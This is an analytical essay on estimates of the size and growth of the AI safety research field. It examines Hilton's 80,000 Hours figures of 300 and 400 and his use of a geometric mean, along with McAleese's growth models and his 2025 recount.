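Only 22% of the authors had more than one paper in about six years. Requiring a second paper cuts the safety-only group by 87%, partly because someone with more papers has more chances to match an ethics keyword and move into the mixed group. Most people with a single paper were probably not working on safety full time, but some were, such as new doctoral students, so requiring two papers would exclude some real specialists.

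Counts of papers also miss full-time researchers who publish outside the venues counted or not at all. Juric and colleagues noted that a considerable amount of interesting safety research appeared only on preprint servers or blogs, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided not to publish most of its work. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints. Their data would omit a full-time alignment theorist who posted only on a forum but include an engineer who spent two weeks on one conference paper.

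The number of authors can rise without any increase in research. In the dataset behind *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, the average AI paper had about two authors in 2000 and about four in later years. If four people now do what two used to do, the headcount doubles but the number of full-time equivalents stays the same. Distinguishing this from real growth in research would require asking authors how they divide their time, which none of these studies did.

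## How 80,000 Hours reached 300 and then 400

Benjamin Hilton made two estimates for 80,000 Hours in 2022. The first, 300, came from a single database. The second, 400, combined three methods and was higher mainly because of one of them, a version of Leech's university model.

### A few hours with AI Watch

*Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, published on 29 August 2022, estimated that about 300 people were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI. Hilton had gone through the organisations in AI Watch and guessed what share of each one's listed employees did such work. He often had to decide whether a research agenda seemed to be about AI safety in particular. This took him three or four hours. He estimated that about two-thirds of the 300 did technical research, or about 200 people, and that the other 100 or so worked in strategy, policy research and advocacy.

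His 90% interval ran from 100 to 1,500 people, or from a third of his estimate to five times his estimate. He therefore considered a large undercount more plausible than an equally large overcount.

Readers found the number surprisingly low. One asked how only 300 people could be working on a problem that had been at the top of the effective altruism movement's agenda for most of a decade. Another, who had met many effective altruists focused on AI, wondered whether the definition favoured certain organisations.

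Hilton replied in September that his definition was strict and would have excluded, for example, the time he spent writing the profile. He also thought 300 was a lot for effective altruism, which had perhaps 10,000 engaged members, of whom 1,000 to 2,000 focused on existential risk or the long-term future. He estimated that about 10% of "these people" worked full time on existential risk from AI. The percentage is rough, since 300 is 3% of the larger group and 15% to 30% of the smaller one. But if nearly everyone in the field came from effective altruism, as he believed, the field could not have been much bigger than the number of suitable people in the movement.

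### Three inputs for the revision

On 19 December 2022 Hilton replaced the 300 with 400, and he explained the change in a forum post the following month. He had made three separate estimates, each in full-time equivalents and each split into technical research and governance:

| Input | Technical mean (90% interval) | Governance mean (90% interval) | Sum of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
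| Adapted Leech model | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
| Adapted McAleese count | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |

For the AI Watch input, Hilton again went through the database one organisation at a time, checking how many staff were listed in total, how many were listed for 2022 and how many of them were researchers. His technical estimate barely changed from the 200 he had reached in August, while his governance estimate rose from about 100 to 151.

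He changed Leech's model more than McAleese's table, where he only moved a few organisations between categories. In Leech's model, he divided the organisations between technical and governance work, adjusted the share of academic computer science that counted as relevant to fit his narrower definition, and added an estimate for relevant academic work outside computer science. The upper end of the resulting interval for technical researchers is almost 15 times the lower end.

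The AI Watch and McAleese totals are almost identical, at 347 and 348, but this is partly luck, because the AI Watch input has 71 fewer technical researchers and 70 more governance staff. For technical researchers alone, the McAleese input is more than a third higher.

### Why he used a geometric mean

To combine the inputs, Hilton multiplied the three means and took the cube root, which gives their geometric mean:

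- technical: (196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312
- governance: (151 × 100 × 81)^(1/3) ≈ 107

The sum is 419, which he published as "around 400". Technical researchers make up 74% of it, hence his "about three quarters".

An ordinary average would have given 348 technical researchers and 111 in governance, or 458 in total. These figures are higher because a high outlier raises an ordinary average more than it raises a geometric mean. An estimate that is 300 too high shifts an ordinary average as much as one that is 300 too low, which makes little sense for a field of about 300 people, where an estimate can easily be 600 too high but can't be 600 too low. A geometric mean works with ratios, so an estimate of twice the true number and an estimate of half of it cancel out.

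*The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* (2021) gives an example in which five people guessed the population of Chile at 10, 20, 20, 30 and 35 million. The true population was around 18 million, which is closer to the geometric mean of their guesses (about 21 million) than to the ordinary average (23 million). One example proves little, but there is a theoretical reason to expect the same elsewhere. If a quantity is the product of many independent factors, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, so the logarithm tends towards a normal distribution, or bell curve. A quantity whose logarithm is normally distributed is called lognormal. It can't fall below zero, it has a long tail of high values, and the geometric mean is the natural way to average estimates of it.

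Leech's model fits this reasoning well because it multiplies the size of a field by several uncertain shares. The reasoning applies less directly to the other two inputs, which are sums over organisations, but their ranges still have roughly the right shape. The adapted McAleese interval extends 157 people below its mean and 285 above. It is roughly symmetric in ratio terms, since the mean is 2.4 times the lower end and the upper end is 2.1 times the mean.

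### From three intervals to one

Hilton also assumed that the distributions were approximately lognormal when he combined the intervals. The calculation below shows the effect of this assumption, though the details of his calculation may have been different.

In a normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. The standard deviation of a lognormal quantity's logarithm, σ, is therefore

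σ = ln(upper end ÷ lower end) ÷ 3.29

For the technical inputs, σ is 0.59 for AI Watch, 0.82 for Leech and 0.49 for McAleese. If their errors are unrelated, the σ of the geometric mean is

√(0.59² + 0.82² + 0.49²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.37

and the 90% interval runs from 312 divided by 1.85 to 312 multiplied by 1.85, or about 170 to 580. If the errors always move together, σ is the plain average of the three values, 0.63, and the interval widens to about 110 to 890.

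Adding governance in the same way, and assuming that a count that is too high for one kind of work is also too high for the other, gives about 230 to 760 people in the first case and 150 to 1,150 in the second. Hilton's published range of 200 to 1,000 falls between them, which seems about right because the errors were certainly related but not identical. The upper end of that range is five times its lower end, compared with 15 times for the August interval.

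The inputs are slightly inconsistent. In a lognormal distribution, the mean is higher than the median because a few very high values pull it up. According to a comment on *Making better estimates with scarce information*, people often use the geometric mean of a low and a high percentile as their best guess, but this gives the median and so understates the expected value. Multiplying the median by e^(σ²/2) corrects this.

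A lognormal distribution with the AI Watch interval has a median of about 202 and a mean of about 241. Hilton calls his figure of 196 a mean, but it is close to the median. His figures for the other two inputs lie between the median and the mean. Using medians throughout would give about 290 technical researchers, and using means about 355. Neither would change the order of magnitude, but the difference of 65 people is more than half his upward revision of the technical figure.

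### How much depends on Leech's model

Dropping one input at a time shows where the 400 comes from:

| Inputs used | Technical | Governance | Total | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 312 | 107 | 419 | 74% |
| Without AI Watch | 394 | 90 | 484 | 81% |
| Without McAleese | 337 | 123 | 460 | 73% |
| Without Leech | 229 | 111 | 340 | 67% |

Without Leech's model, the result is 340 people, two-thirds of them technical, which is fairly close to the August estimate. The model therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the increase from 300 to 419 and most of the change in the technical share.

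It also had the widest uncertainty interval of the three inputs, but an unweighted geometric mean gives it the same influence as the others. A common alternative is to weight each input by 1/σ², so that less certain inputs count for less. This gives about 276 technical researchers and 104 people in governance, or 380 in total. That still rounds to 400, so the headline figure does not depend on equal weights, although the 312 does.

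Averaging these inputs is also questionable because it makes sense only if they all measure the same group and differ only through error. Hilton tried to ensure this by applying one definition to all three, but Leech built his model to capture university research that lists of safety organisations leave out. That research should be added to the organisational counts if it belongs in the total, and otherwise the model should not raise the estimate at all. The geometric mean is a compromise between these options. The Leech input is 580 technical researchers, 351 more than the geometric mean of the other two inputs (229). Including it raises the result by 83, so the method in effect counts about a quarter of the extra researchers, which may be a reasonable share, although nobody chose it for that reason.

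The inputs also share sources. All three cover DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and both Rice and McAleese took names from staff pages. Leech had consulted AI Watch for *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. McAleese listed Hilton's August figure first among the past estimates he reviewed, so he knew it before he published his own. Hilton also decided what counted as direct work in all three, so if his definition was too strict, every input was too low and averaging them could not correct the error.

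The two organisational inputs support an estimate of 200 to 270 technical researchers. Any higher estimate depends on how much university work to include.

### Eight hundred people in complementary roles

Hilton separately estimated how many people support the work without doing it themselves. For each relevant organisation with enough data in AI Watch, he calculated the ratio of researchers to staff in 2022. He used the average of these ratios to estimate the number of support staff in the whole field. The mean estimate was 770, which he rounded to 800, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357.

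The lower end can't be taken literally, since AI Impacts alone had two support staff. The interval is so wide because a small change in the ratio has a large effect on the answer. Suppose there are 419 direct workers:

| Direct workers as a share of all staff | Implied support staff |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 2 |
| 50% | 419 |
| 35% | 778 |
| 15% | 2,374 |

The two ends of Hilton's interval thus correspond roughly to a field with almost no support staff and one where support staff make up 85% of the workforce. AI Watch listed some organisations' staff much more completely than others', so ratios calculated from it would vary a lot even if all the organisations were run the same way. Hilton also treated the ratio as normally distributed, and a wide normal distribution gives some probability to values that no real field would have. The interval shows that his data could not determine the number.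 Wiblin's guess that about half of an organisation's staff are not researchers would give roughly 400, which is at least as credible as 800.

The label "complementary roles" also covers more people than the method can count. In the August profile, these roles included journalism and "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. A ratio of researchers to staff at safety organisations can't account for people who do this work elsewhere, such as a donor employed by a bank.

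In his reply to readers in September, Hilton had said that ambiguities such as whether to count an organisation's operations team seemed much smaller than the errors in the data. His later figures suggest that the choice of whom to count makes the bigger difference. Adding 800 complementary workers would triple the total, while the upper end of his interval for direct workers is two and a half times his estimate.

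### Why he stopped after two days

Hilton spent about two days on the revision and gave three reasons for not continuing. A field of 400 people was still highly neglected, so he doubted that greater precision would affect anyone's decisions. He thought the underlying data contained large errors that more work could not easily reduce. Even a much longer study would depend on subjective judgements about whom to include.

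His claim about the data is the least convincing, because readers had corrected several of McAleese's rows within a few days. Hilton could have sent his list to the 20 or so largest organisations and asked each how many people worked full time on safety. Their answers could have narrowed the gap between 196 and 267, though they would not have settled how to treat universities.

He also hoped that his mistakes would roughly cancel out, as they often do in Fermi estimates. Mistakes about individual organisations probably did cancel out, but a mistake in the definition would not have.

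Some readers mainly wanted help interpreting the number. One suggested publishing similar estimates for other problems alongside it. Another asked how many people should be working on AI risk, since the profile didn't make clear whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. McAleese replied in October 2025 that at least a few thousand full-time equivalents seemed necessary, judging by what similar problems had required in the past.

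### A better estimate, not a bigger field

In his note on the revision, Hilton describes the new figure as a "(hopefully!) improved estimate, rather than a notable change in the number of researchers". His inputs support this. The technical estimate from AI Watch was about 200 in August and 196 in December, so the rise to 312 came entirely from adding the other two methods. Real growth from 300 to 400 in less than four months would, at that rate, more than double the field in a year. The new figure was also well within the August interval and close to the geometric mean of its bounds, 387.

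People who repeated the figure sometimes left out these details. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* gives the estimate as about 400 researchers working directly on AI alignment, which counts roughly 100 governance researchers and advocates as alignment researchers. 80,000 Hours' current profile, *Loss of control*, again gives the organisation's 2022 estimate as about 300 people, the figure that Hilton replaced in December 2022.

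## What the figures show about growth before ChatGPT

Hilton's revision from 300 to 400 people would look like rapid growth on a graph, although he had only changed his method. Many other pairs of figures from this period mislead in the same way, because different people produced them with different definitions. A pair converts to an annual rate as follows:

annual growth = (later count ÷ earlier count)^(1 ÷ years between them) − 1

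### Rates from mismatched figures

| Earlier figure | Later figure | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Vox, 50 in 2020 | 300 in 2022 | 145% |
| Vox, 50, if it describes 2018 | 300 in 2022 | 57% |
| Todd, 30 in 2017 | Todd's first estimate, 100 in 2022 | 27% |
| Todd, 30 in 2017 | Todd's second estimate, 300 in 2022 | 58% |
| State of AI Report, fewer than 100 in 2021 | State of AI Report, 300 in 2022 | More than 200% |

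The 145% growth rate depends on whose estimate of 300 is used, because Hilton and McAleese counted different people. About a third of the people in Hilton's August estimate did governance work or advocacy, and using only his 200 technical researchers lowers the rate to 100%. McAleese's 300 were all technical, but they included graduate students and interns whom Vox may not have counted. The rate depends just as much on the date of Vox's figure, since the growth took four years instead of two if that figure describes 2018.

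Todd's 27% is more believable. He gave both numbers in the same Twitter thread, so he probably defined the field the same way for both. If that definition was too narrow, both numbers are too low, but the ratio between them may still be about right. They were guesses, though, and he later said that the thread had missed the last year of growth. If his 100 describes 2021, the rate rises to 35%. The 58% comes from another mismatched pair of estimates, because he took the second from other people's data.

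The State of AI Report's two figures cover different groups, because the 2022 figure came from Hilton. The earlier figure is also only an upper limit. The implied growth is 300% if the true earlier number was 75, and 500% if it was 50.

An error in the starting estimate changes the annual growth rate more when the period is short. If Vox's 50 should have been 100, the two-year rate falls from 145% to 73% a year. Doubling Todd's figure for 2017 lowers his five-year rate from 27% to 11%. Nobody knew the size of the field in 2020 to within a factor of two, so a rate calculated from 2020 to 2022 is weak evidence of how fast the field grew.

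### McAleese's growth model

McAleese avoided mixing definitions by estimating the field's whole history from one list. The second table in his September 2022 post has 18 rows and gives each technical group's founding year and current size. He assumed that each group grew linearly from zero researchers in its founding year to its 2022 size. OpenAI, for example, was listed with 20 researchers and a founding year of 2016, so his estimate for 2019 is 10. He added up the groups for each year and fitted an exponential curve to the totals. The curve rises by 28% a year from 2000 onwards, and a similar curve for the number of organisations rises by 14% a year.

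The drawback is that he had observed only the sizes for 2022. All the earlier values come from the founding dates and the straight-line assumption, and a different assumption gives a very different history. Suppose instead that each group reached its 2022 size at once and then stayed there. Applying both rules to his 18 rows, with the groups from 2022 at full size in that year, gives these totals:

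| Year | Straight-line growth | Constant size |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 80 | 160 |
| 2020 | 107 | 168 |
| 2021 | 137 | 197 |
| 2022 | 237 | 237 |
| **Growth per year, 2019 to 2022** | **44%** | **14%** |

The true figure could lie outside this range, but the straight-line rule fits the early years better. For 2017, when Todd thought there were 30 researchers, the straight-line rule gives about 40 and the constant rule gives 110.

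Neither column gives 28%, because McAleese's rate is an average over 22 years, for most of which the field was tiny. It is not an estimate for 2019 to 2022. The 14% average for organisations obscures recent growth even more. His table has one organisation in 2000 and 18 rows in 2022, which works out at 14% a year, but half of the 18 started in 2021 or 2022, so the number doubled in under two years.

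Some of that acceleration may come from how he made the list. He looked for groups that existed in September 2022, so the list includes young groups that would soon fail but leaves out similar groups that had already closed. It therefore undercounts researchers in earlier years. If 20 people worked in 2019 at groups that later closed, the straight-line total for that year would be 100 instead of 80, and annual growth would drop from 44% to 33%. People who left the field from a surviving group have the same effect.

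Moves between groups also distort the model's estimates. The 20 researchers at OpenAI in 2022 don't include anyone who had already left for Anthropic. The model bases its estimates of OpenAI's earlier numbers on those 20 and puts Anthropic at zero in 2021, so the 2019 total leaves out a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and at Anthropic in 2022. OpenAI could have had more safety researchers in 2020 than in 2022, which a model that assumes steady growth cannot represent.

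McAleese also never updated this table when he corrected his main one, so it adds up to 237 rather than 277. It still lists 30 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and 15 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and it leaves out GoodAI. It keeps the original Alignment Forum row of 50 people, some of whom he had already counted at their employers. He dated that row to 2018, when the forum opened, so the model adds 12.5 forum researchers a year from 2018 and assumes that none of them worked on alignment earlier. Removing the row lowers the straight-line growth rate only from 44% to 40%, so the overlap affects the estimated size of the field much more than its estimated growth rate.

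The founding years are also approximate. McAleese called his dates for three university groups rough guesses. He dated David Krueger's Cambridge group to 2016, although the State of AI Report described it as new in 2021. He correctly said the model was fairly robust to these guesses. Moving Krueger's seven researchers to 2021 lowers the 2019 total by only 3.5.

### What founding dates show by themselves

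The founding dates are more useful without any assumption about how each group grew. Nine groups on McAleese's list started in 2021 or 2022:

| Year | Groups | Researchers in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Anthropic (15), Redwood Research (12), Alignment Research Center (2) | 29 |
| 2022 | Center for AI Safety (10), Fund for Alignment Research (10), Conjecture (10), Aligned AI (4), Apart Research (4), Encultured AI (2) | 40 |
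| **Total** | | **69** |

These 69 people were a quarter of his 277 researchers. If all of them had been new and nothing else had changed, the field would have grown from 208 people at the end of 2020 to 277 in September 2022, or about 18% a year. But some, such as Anthropic's founders, had moved from older groups. If a third of the 69 already had full-time safety jobs in 2020, the rate falls to about 11%.

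Any faster growth must have come from older organisations and independent researchers, whose starting dates McAleese did not record. If Vox's figure of 50 people at the end of 2020 is right, at least 227 of the 277 must have joined afterwards. The nine new groups and the "Other" row account for only 149 of them, even if everyone in both was a newcomer. The remaining 78 would have to be among the 128 researchers at other organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, which had both existed for more than 15 years. That is hard to believe, so the two figures almost certainly use different definitions of a researcher.

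A more moderate scenario still allows fast growth. It uses invented shares, in which two-thirds of the people at the nine new groups, half of the "Other" row and a quarter of the researchers everywhere else had joined the field since the end of 2020. That would make 118 people newcomers and leave about 159 in the field at the end of 2020, so growth would be about 37% a year. If 20 people had also left the field since then, growth would be 28% a year.

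Two counts of Alignment Forum authors, made two years apart, give separate evidence of growth. In 2020 Leech found 94 people who had posted since late 2018, a period of well over a year. McAleese's curve for 2022 implies about 115 authors in only six months. More people were therefore writing about alignment on the site, and this comparison doesn't depend on how Leech or McAleese defined an organisation. It can't give a growth rate for full-time researchers, because many of the authors had other jobs and the periods have different lengths.

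This evidence makes it very likely that the field was growing before ChatGPT. Growth of 20% to 40% a year between 2020 and 2022 would fit the dates when institutions were founded, even if most staff at the older ones were not new. Growth could have been faster if nearly all the independent researchers had started recently. McAleese expected growth to continue because of rising funding, growing interest and more tractable research, but headcounts alone cannot show what caused the growth.

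### The 2025 recount

In September 2025 McAleese published a new count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which lists 604 technical full-time equivalents at active organisations. His rounded totals went from 300 to 600 in three years, or 26% a year. The unrounded totals, 277 and 604, give 30%. Both rates are close to the 28% from his old model, but the two lists cover different parts of the field. Matching the organisations in them shows where the 604 worked:

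| Organisations | Full-time equivalents in 2025 |
|---|---|
| On the 2022 technical list | 223 |
| Dated to 2022 or earlier, but not on that list | 143 |
| Dated to 2023 or later | 238 |
| **Total** | **604** |

Excluding the "Other" row, the organisations on the 2022 list grew from 197 researchers in 2022 to 223 in 2025, an increase of 13%. Anthropic grew from 15 to 40 and Apart Research from 4 to 30, but the Center for Human-Compatible AI went from 25 to 10, partly because McAleese had counted students and interns generously in 2022. He also marked three groups as having closed in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute, Sam Bowman's group at New York University and the technical side of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

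Most of the increase therefore came from organisations new to his list. The 238 people at the newest ones are real additions to the list since 2022, though some had probably worked elsewhere in the field before. The UK's AI Security Institute accounts for 50 of them. The 143 are harder to interpret because their organisations already existed in 2022 by his own dating, so part of the apparent growth is a correction of his earlier omissions. Some of these people may also have been counted in the old "Other" row.

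McAleese also changed his growth model, which now assigns each organisation its 2025 size in every year since it started. For example, the model counts 30 full-time equivalents at Google DeepMind in 2010 because there are 30 in 2025. The fitted curves rise by 21% a year for researchers and 24% for organisations.

Readers noticed that this had raised the figures for past years. One pointed out that McAleese now counted more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while his old model had fewer than 50. The reader suspected that McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, and that the new count might also be too low by 50% to 100%. McAleese replied that he had included more organisations and now assumed that their sizes stayed constant instead of growing in a straight line.

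The second reason explains almost the entire change for 2016. Under the constant rule, his 2022 table gives 110 researchers for that year and the 2025 list gives 108, so the extra organisations added nothing overall. This weakens the reader's estimate of the undercount, which treated a change in the model as newly discovered people. The reader's criticism has more merit for 2022. The 143 people at organisations he had missed would add about half to his count of 277 if they all worked there in 2022 and none were already counted under "Other". The real shortfall was probably much smaller, since several of those organisations were only just starting.

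Another reader remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research in 2015, while the new model gave about 50. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high and suggested that it might be more realistic to assume each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. He had used nearly the same rule in 2022, and it gives 22 people for 2015. He also noted that the rule doesn't fit some organisations, which hire quickly and then stay the same size.

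For the years before ChatGPT, the new model gives 134 researchers in 2019, 154 in 2020, 264 in 2021 and 386 in 2022. Average growth is 42% a year, close to the 44% from the old table under the straight-line rule, but the agreement is accidental. The new model counts some hiring from 2023 to 2025 as if it had happened in 2021 and 2022, which makes those two years look like a boom whether or not there was one. For example, it assigns Anthropic 40 researchers in 2021, the year the company was founded, while McAleese's estimate a year later was only 15.

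The 2025 list also still omits some closed organisations. The three closed groups it includes all lasted until 2024, so none shut down before ChatGPT. Encultured AI, which had two researchers on the 2022 list, does not appear at all, so a 2022 count reconstructed from the 2025 list would leave out those two people.

### The forecast of 1,000 researchers

In 2022 McAleese used the 28% curve to predict that the number of technical researchers would grow from about 200 to 1,000 by 2028. In the conclusion of the same post, he started from his actual count of about 300 and wrote that the number would reach 1,000 by 2030, which requires growth of only 16% a year.

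The model's value for 2025 was 484, about 20% below the 604 he found. If the number kept growing at 21% a year from September 2025, it would reach 1,000 in the spring of 2028, so the forecast looked roughly on course. But the comparison obscures how well the model did, because the recount includes organisations he had overlooked. Without their 143 people, the total would be 461, slightly below the prediction. The comparison is also looser because he has no 2025 equivalent of the 50 forum authors in the original table.

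In March 2024 a forum user called Vaipan asked how the figure of 400 people in AI safety and governance had changed. McAleese answered by applying his 28% annual growth rate to that total for a year and a half, which gives about 580. He had estimated the rate for technical researchers alone, and he suspected that the number in academia had grown faster than the number at new organisations connected with effective altruism. His combined total for 2025 was 1,100, which implies growth of 40% a year from the 400 of 2022. Part of that growth came from a broader list of governance organisations, which now included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. He dated the founding of these two policy research organisations to 2018 and 2017 but had not counted them in 2022.

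A rate from one training programme is in the same range. Ryan Kidd of MATS (formerly SERI MATS) reported in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that applications from mentors were rising by 50% a year but the number of researchers going into jobs by only 25%. These figures cover only the programme and come from a period after ChatGPT, but they show that applications can grow twice as fast as employment, which makes interest in AI safety a poor substitute for a count of researchers.

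Even at 20% or 30% a year, the number of safety researchers may have grown more slowly than the rest of AI. One reader of the 2025 analysis estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If so, safety researchers were a shrinking share of the total, though their number was growing.

### Current totals

80,000 Hours now gives a much larger number, but for a much broader group. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence. Those risks include small groups using AI to seize power, easier access to biological weapons, and the treatment of AI systems that might have interests of their own. 80,000 Hours' profile on loss of control gives both a figure of a few thousand people working on major AI risks and its estimate of 300 for 2022.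 If "a few thousand" means 3,000, the field would have grown tenfold in four years, or by 78% a year. However, the earlier figure came from a strict count of direct work on existential risk, and 80,000 Hours does not explain how it reached the new one, so the two figures are no better a measure of growth than Vox's 50 and McAleese's 300.

The other recent figure is for staff at AI companies. In March 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) said that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, or roughly 300 people on a large airliner. This rough estimate can't be compared with the 2022 figure for the whole field to measure growth, because it concerned only companies and the harms Olson described included factual errors and damage to users' mental health, which McAleese excluded. McAleese's 2025 list has 90 technical full-time equivalents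 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together. At the three of those companies that were also on his 2022 list, the number rose from 55 to 85, or about 16% a year.
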